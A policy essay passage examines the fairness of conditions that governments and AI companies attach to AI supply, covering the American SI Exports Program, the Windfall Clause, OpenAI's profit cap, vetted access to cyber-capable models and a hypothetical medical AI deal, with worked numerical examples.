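
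The safety argument for the condition is fairly strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one disaster that year is nearly 10%. Competition could also make each project more dangerous. A supplier might therefore sincerely want fewer projects.

They do not show that the supplier's project should be the one to continue. Being the most advanced, it may also be the most dangerous. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking America in computing power. An Emirati official would be right to distinguish keeping America ahead from guarding chips against thieves. An American official could reply that a democracy with experienced developers is a safer leader.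 Even if that is true, it gives the leader a reason to accept audits that would prove it.

The condition would be much easier to accept if it applied to everyone above a certain level of risk, as in the conditional treaty, and ended on a fixed date unless members renewed it. Otherwise the recipient gives up the ability to supply itself, which is its best protection against a higher price later.

### Leaving out Chinese technology

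The American AI Exports Program, recently renamed the American SI Exports Program, shows why it matters how far a condition reaches. Under its call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026), groups of companies offer packages that cover chips, data, models, security and applications. American officials then promote the chosen packages abroad. The companies may get faster review of export licences and help finding government finance, but the programme guarantees neither.

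No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be controlled by one. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists these countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and describes China as the main target. Packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. Applicants must disclose any hardware from Chinese suppliers, and American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. A foreign company can lead on hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only for its own country.

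These terms bind the sellers. The call for proposals does not forbid a buyer to use Chinese technology elsewhere, and it allows a sale to cover only some parts of a package. A Kenyan ministry could therefore buy an American system for its hospitals and run a Chinese model in its schools. Because buyers keep that choice, the exclusion is not coercive. It is also partly a security measure, since a supplier can reasonably refuse to vouch for a system that someone else could secretly control. The 51% rule has more to do with American jobs than with security.

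The demand would be much harder to justify if it covered the whole country. In the worked example, a recipient that can fall back on an open-weight model pays a sole supplier 3.5 and ends up with 106.5. If it has to give up that model and has no other, the price rises to 6 and it ends up with 104. So a ban on Chinese technology could cost the recipient 2.5 a year, all of which would go to the supplier, even if the recipient never wanted to use the Chinese model.

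GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) warns that Washington could move in this direction by making access to restricted technology depend on buying the rest of the American system, or by tying AI purchases to concessions on other issues. Simpson Thacher thinks future licences could require buyers to cut their ties with Chinese AI companies. None of this has happened under the programme so far. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 groups in November 2026, and that a second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without a full package. The second phase makes it easier for buyers to pick what they want.

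The programme does less well on equal application and known rules. In August 2026, GPPi reported that Washington was still debating whether to restrict American companies' own use of Chinese open-weight models. It would be hard to justify telling a foreign hospital that a model is too dangerous while a hospital in Ohio uses it. Commerce also chooses packages by its view of the national interest rather than a fixed scoring formula, which GPPi fears leaves room for favouritism. The rules are public, but American officials wrote them for American sellers, and recipients had no comparable role.

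### Political support and other conflicts

A demand for unrelated political support fails the relatedness test but can pass most of the others. One vote on a minor resolution is a small concession, the supplier can state its terms in advance, and the recipient has no further obligation once it has voted. A promise to stay away from frontier AI is related to a serious danger, but it may be a much larger sacrifice and last for decades, so many governments would rather give the vote. The relatedness test concerns only the supplier's reason for a condition, so a condition can pass it and still ask for too much.

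How much it matters that a condition is related to the benefit should depend on where the supplier's power comes from. If a state is lending its own money to a country that has other lenders, asking for an unrelated vote in return is ordinary diplomacy. If it is lifting a security control, neither a vote nor a required investment in the supplier's economy, which raised the price of the Gulf deals, is a substitute for safety. If it is withholding a medicine that people will die without, it shouldn't ask for either. The law of treaties makes none of these distinctions, because it counts only military force as coercion.

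The basic rights test differs from the others because the person who loses a right is often not the one who receives the benefit. A supplier can compensate a government for a burdensome inspection by lowering its price, but the lower price doesn't compensate a dissident whose name the government has handed over. We should therefore treat this test as a limit and weigh only the others against each other.

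The hardest conflict is between the supplier's security and the recipient's freedom to leave. A country that can never leave is permanently in the supplier's power, but one that can leave at any time could collect the chips, end the inspections and start building what it had promised not to build. The best compromise is probably to let the obligations last as long as the goods do. A country that left would get no new chips or models, and would either return the chips it had or keep them under inspection until they wore out. It could do as it liked with technology it developed or bought elsewhere. This would not work for a downloaded model, which never wears out and cannot be returned, so a supplier worried about what a country might do after leaving should provide access to a dangerous model only through its own servers.

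## Conditions an AI company may attach

When a dangerous model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides who may use it. Companies seem to have more freedom in such decisions than governments do. A baker may stop supplying a restaurant because he dislikes the owner, but a tax office may not treat citizens differently out of dislike. However, companies are unelected, so they have no obvious standing to tell a country what its laws should be. Both points are roughly right, but each has exceptions that matter for AI.

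### When a company may not refuse

English common law required innkeepers to take any traveller who could pay a reasonable price, partly because someone turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. Water and electricity companies have similar duties today. The argument for extending these duties to AI runs as follows:

1. People need some goods in order to live and work normally.
2. If a single firm controls such a good and nobody can easily replace it, the firm's refusal can do serious harm.
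3. A firm in that position must therefore serve anyone who meets reasonable terms.
4. Some AI services are, or will soon be, goods of this kind.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes AI as increasingly "on a par with electricity", which comes close to conceding the last step. But most current AI does not fit the description in the second step, because a ministry can usually run an open-weight model instead. The argument works better for a treatment that only one company's model can design.

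American antitrust law gives limited support to the view that a developer should not deny its model to any country building a competitor. In a similar case, *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a power company broke the law by refusing to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own local networks. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court stressed that firms are generally free to choose their customers and warned that forcing them to share could discourage investment. That worry is smaller if the firm may charge enough to recover its costs.

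A utility may disconnect a household for not paying or for having wiring that could start a fire, but not for supporting a particular political party. A company that controls an essential good may therefore still set conditions about payment and safety, but not unrelated ones.

### Private power without a mandate

American officials have no more of a mandate from Kenyans than OpenAI has, even if they can say that American voters authorised their foreign policy. But a state that makes harsh demands may have to defend them in its legislature or before an international court, while a company answers mainly to its investors, who may profit from such demands.

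Companies have sometimes put pressure on governments for good reasons. From 1977, many American companies in South Africa signed the Sullivan Principles, which committed them to desegregate their workplaces and pay black and white workers equally. A later version also asked them to work against the apartheid laws. The companies had no mandate from South African voters, but most South Africans could not vote. The objection that a company is overriding a public decision is much weaker when most of the public had no say in that decision.

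A company's terms can also carry out a government's decision. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. A foreign hospital that couldn't get the model would have had a complaint mainly against the US government.

### The Windfall Clause

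A company can give up some of its power over recipients by committing itself in advance. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits. (OpenAI helped to fund the report.) They treat annual profits of at least 1% of the world's output as a windfall, although small payments would begin earlier, so that everyone could check that the system works. They offer these rates only as an illustration:

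| Annual profits before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $24.12 billion plus $464 billion, or $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. A company today would owe far less. If world output is about $115 trillion, a company with profits of $150 billion would owe $350 million.

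The proposal relies on companies signing before they know who will win. In a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) gave a company a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion and put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value. At their stated discount rate of 10%, the cost is closer to $1.1 billion, but a large company could afford either sum. In 2015, the largest corporate donor gave $447 million in cash.

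*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later technical report, suggests another reason to sign. In its model of an AI race, a clause signed early can often make every firm behave safely and still raise every firm's expected payoff, provided that no clear leader has emerged.

Some people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to that, but point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, while a clause could pay people anywhere. Evasion is a bigger problem, because a company could move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest binding all of the company's affiliates, but concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that intentionally breaks its commitment.

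They also tell companies that signing could reduce the risk of hostile regulation, heavy taxes or expropriation, because governments that expect to gain from a company's success may leave it alone. So even a donation that places no conditions on governments may give the company some influence. Such a donation is still much better than an explicit bargain, because a country still gets its share if it regulates the company.

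### OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues mention OpenAI's profit cap as a similar model. From 2019, the company's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, when it gave all its owners ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation got 26% (then worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will get more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

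Whether this was good for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors take the first $1 trillion and given the nonprofit everything above that.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
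| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit in ordinary futures and probably much worse in the extreme ones the Windfall Clause was meant for. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends it in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), arguing that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. He has a point, since the cap might have deterred the investors whose money OpenAI needed to become valuable. But the change shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, while people in other countries who stood to gain from the cap had no say.

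### Money with and without strings

Suppose a company has 4 to give to a recipient with an income of 100. If the gift is unconditional, the recipient has 104 and decides how to spend it. A corrupt ruler might take the money, but the company can reduce this risk by paying citizens directly.

A company may instead restrict what the money is spent on, which leaves the recipient free to make its own laws. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Suppose our recipient must spend its 4 on clinics. If it already spends 10 of its own money on them, it can move 4 of that elsewhere, and the restriction changes very little. If it would have spent only 1 of the 4 on clinics, and values the other 3 half as much there as elsewhere, the gift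 is worth 2.5 to it.

Now suppose the company will pay the 4 only if the government repeals a tax that costs the company 3 a year. The recipient ends up with 101. The company can announce a gift of 4, but after the tax saving it has spent only 1 to change the law. If a later parliament restores the tax, the country will lose the payment, so today's government has made a decision that belongs to future voters more expensive.

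Some conditions about policy are reasonable. For example, a donor may ask a government to publish accounts of how it spends a gift, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the money reached the clinics it was meant for.

### Who distributes the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies that pay. They suggest that the public could elect some of its leaders, or that international organisations could have a say. They also suggest giving the companies some influence, which makes it easier to persuade them to sign but harder to stop them from rewarding friendly governments.

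Even a neutral formula involves a political choice, such as whether to divide the money equally among people or among countries. Splitting the $488 billion payment among 10 billion people would give each person about $49. Splitting it among 193 countries would give each country $2.5 billion, which is roughly $250,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people and less than $2 per person in India.

At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and one of them was due to leave that board within a year. This overlap helps the Foundation supervise the company, but largely the same people then oversee both the business and its charitable spending. They might sincerely come to believe that the best way to help a country is to give it ChatGPT. It would be safer for the company to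 set the amount it gives by formula and let an independent body, with members from recipient countries, decide where the money goes.

### What companies ask of their users

Most conditions that companies set today concern access rather than money, and the most common are use policies. OpenAI forbids anyone, including governments, to use its models for mass surveillance, persecution or weapons of mass destruction. A government can have ChatGPT adapted to its language and laws, but the adaptation may not change the balance of facts. If local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user that it has done so. OpenAI says it sets these limits because human safety and human rights are paramount.

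These rules mainly limit misuse, and would rule out the system that helped a ruler hunt down strikers. The rule about omissions also has a political effect, because it makes censorship visible. One objection is that a private company shouldn't decide such matters for a whole country. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Privacy International asks who controls the AI that governments buy, and whether public services are becoming private black boxes. OpenAI partly agrees with the objection. Its principles for national security work, as quoted by NeuronFeed, describe its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". But it reserves the right to suspend or end a partnership with a government whose conduct persistently conflicts with those principles. That is reasonable when a government is persecuting people, but in lesser disputes a public service needs notice and someone independent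 to appeal to.

**Ownership.** In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in China or other places Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic says it made the rule because such companies could use its models to build products that end up serving hostile armies and intelligence services. Anthropic loses customers under the rule, so it is hard to see it simply as a way to protect its market. The rule does have a political side. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for technological sanctions on China.

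Critics can object that ownership, like the headquarters test in the November chip rule, is a crude guide to danger. Anthropic's rule may also help the competitors it targets. RTÉ says the absence of American chatbots from China has spurred the growth of Chinese ones. The best defence of the rule is that Anthropic can check who owns a company much more easily than it can predict what the company will do.

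### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

Anthropic still reserves Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, for vetted organisations, which now include biology researchers as well as cyberdefenders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users must normally let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would similarly give only a limited group of testers access to Astra's full capabilities.

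The companies say they give defenders early access as a head start, because the same skill can repair a hospital's software or break into it. Anthropic's first partners, roughly 50 organisations, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries.

Critics mostly accept the danger and object to who gets left out. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) adds that countries without early warning can't prepare before the risks spread. Just Security expects schools, hospitals and utilities that can't defend themselves to move to services run by a few large companies. A condition can therefore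 be a real safeguard and still bring more business to the company that sets it or to that company's partners.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested repairs. A clinic in Malawi could safely use such a product without passing the vetting that direct access requires. This weakens the case for excluding poor countries from the benefits, though somebody still has to pay for the product. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for securing open-source software will help clinics indirectly, because many of them use such software.

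### OpenAI for Countries

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it offered governments help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, and a joint fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI (2025) said this would support "continued US-led AI leadership". In its paper on security for the programme, OpenAI specified that the investment would expand Stargate in the United States, and listed maintaining "our technology leadership" first among its principles.

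The investment condition protects OpenAI's market and serves American policy, but does little to limit misuse. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, offered a political defence in Axios's *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), saying that the world would soon have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Sherwood News objected to a "sovereign" AI project needing Washington's approval. The Decoder complained that OpenAI's plans left Europe as little more than a market and a place to put infrastructure. Democratic AI is a worthy aim, but it doesn't justify making a democracy such as Canada pay for data centres in Texas.

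Later agreements have sometimes required much less. Malta arranged free ChatGPT Plus for its citizens. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding deal that commits Chile to no investment or purchases. Chile can walk away without penalty, so the deal is not coercive. OpenAI still has a commercial interest in training civil servants, who may later want to buy what they have learned to use.

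### Free medical AI, at a price

Suppose a company offers a poor country a free AI system that reads scans and suggests diagnoses. In return, the company wants exclusive use of the country's health records and a promise that the government will never regulate the system. The country has few doctors and no comparable system, so accepting the offer would save many lives.

The request for data is at least related to the product, since a system trained on local patients will probably serve them better. It resembles the HIV study in which patients gave samples and data in return for free treatment. But the records concern individual patients, so a minister's consent isn't enough to give up their privacy. The company should remove names, keep the records in the country, and let patients opt out without losing their care. OpenAI promises local control over data in its OpenAI for Countries program,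 which suggests that a company can do business on such terms. The contract should also cover what happens when it ends, because nobody can easily remove records from a model trained on them.

Exclusive use of the records is harder to defend. Suppose the system adds 10 to the country's income and costs the company 2 to provide. The records are worth 5 to the company if it alone can use them and 4 if others can too. Exclusivity therefore gains the company 1, but it costs the country 3 because its universities and other companies can't use the records.

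| Terms | Country's final income | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free system, exclusive records | 107 | 3 |
| Free system, shared records | 110 | 2 |
| System at a price of 2, shared records | 108 | 4 |

Both sides do better if the country pays 2 and keeps the right to share its records. A country without cash could offer a longer licence instead. This would not work if exclusivity were worth more than an extra 3 to the company. But exclusivity would most likely be worth that much because it keeps competitors from building a rival system, which would leave the country dependent on one supplier.

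The promise not to regulate is much worse. If the system misses tumours in women under 40, those women need someone with the power to investigate, order a correction or stop its use. They are not parties to the deal, and the promise would bind governments not yet elected. The company would become the only judge of its own product, a role for which it has no public mandate. However low the price, it would not compensate a patient whose cancer the system missed.

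The company could say that it fears arbitrary treatment. A future minister might ban the system to favour a relative's firm, or seize it once the company has paid for the training. This fear is reasonable, but narrower promises would address it. The government could agree to give notice of new rules, apply them equally to competitors, and pay compensation if it takes the company's property. Foreign investors already have similar protections, which don't prevent ordinary health regulation. For example, Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets under an investment treaty, but the tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016.

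A defender of the offer could still say that an unregulated system is better than none. If it saves 5,000 people a year and its mistakes kill 200, a government with no other choice might be right to sign. That would not excuse the company, which could drop the demand, just as someone offering medicine in return for a vote could. If the patients' severe need gives them a claim to the treatment, demanding the promise in return is also a threat.

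California has not had to make such a choice. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026, weeks after a lawsuit, the state's agencies got ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and usage at half price. Anthropic had already made a similar deal with the state, so California had more than one supplier. The poor country has only one, but it can still answer each demand separately, by offering shared records and fair notice of new rules while keeping its power to regulate.
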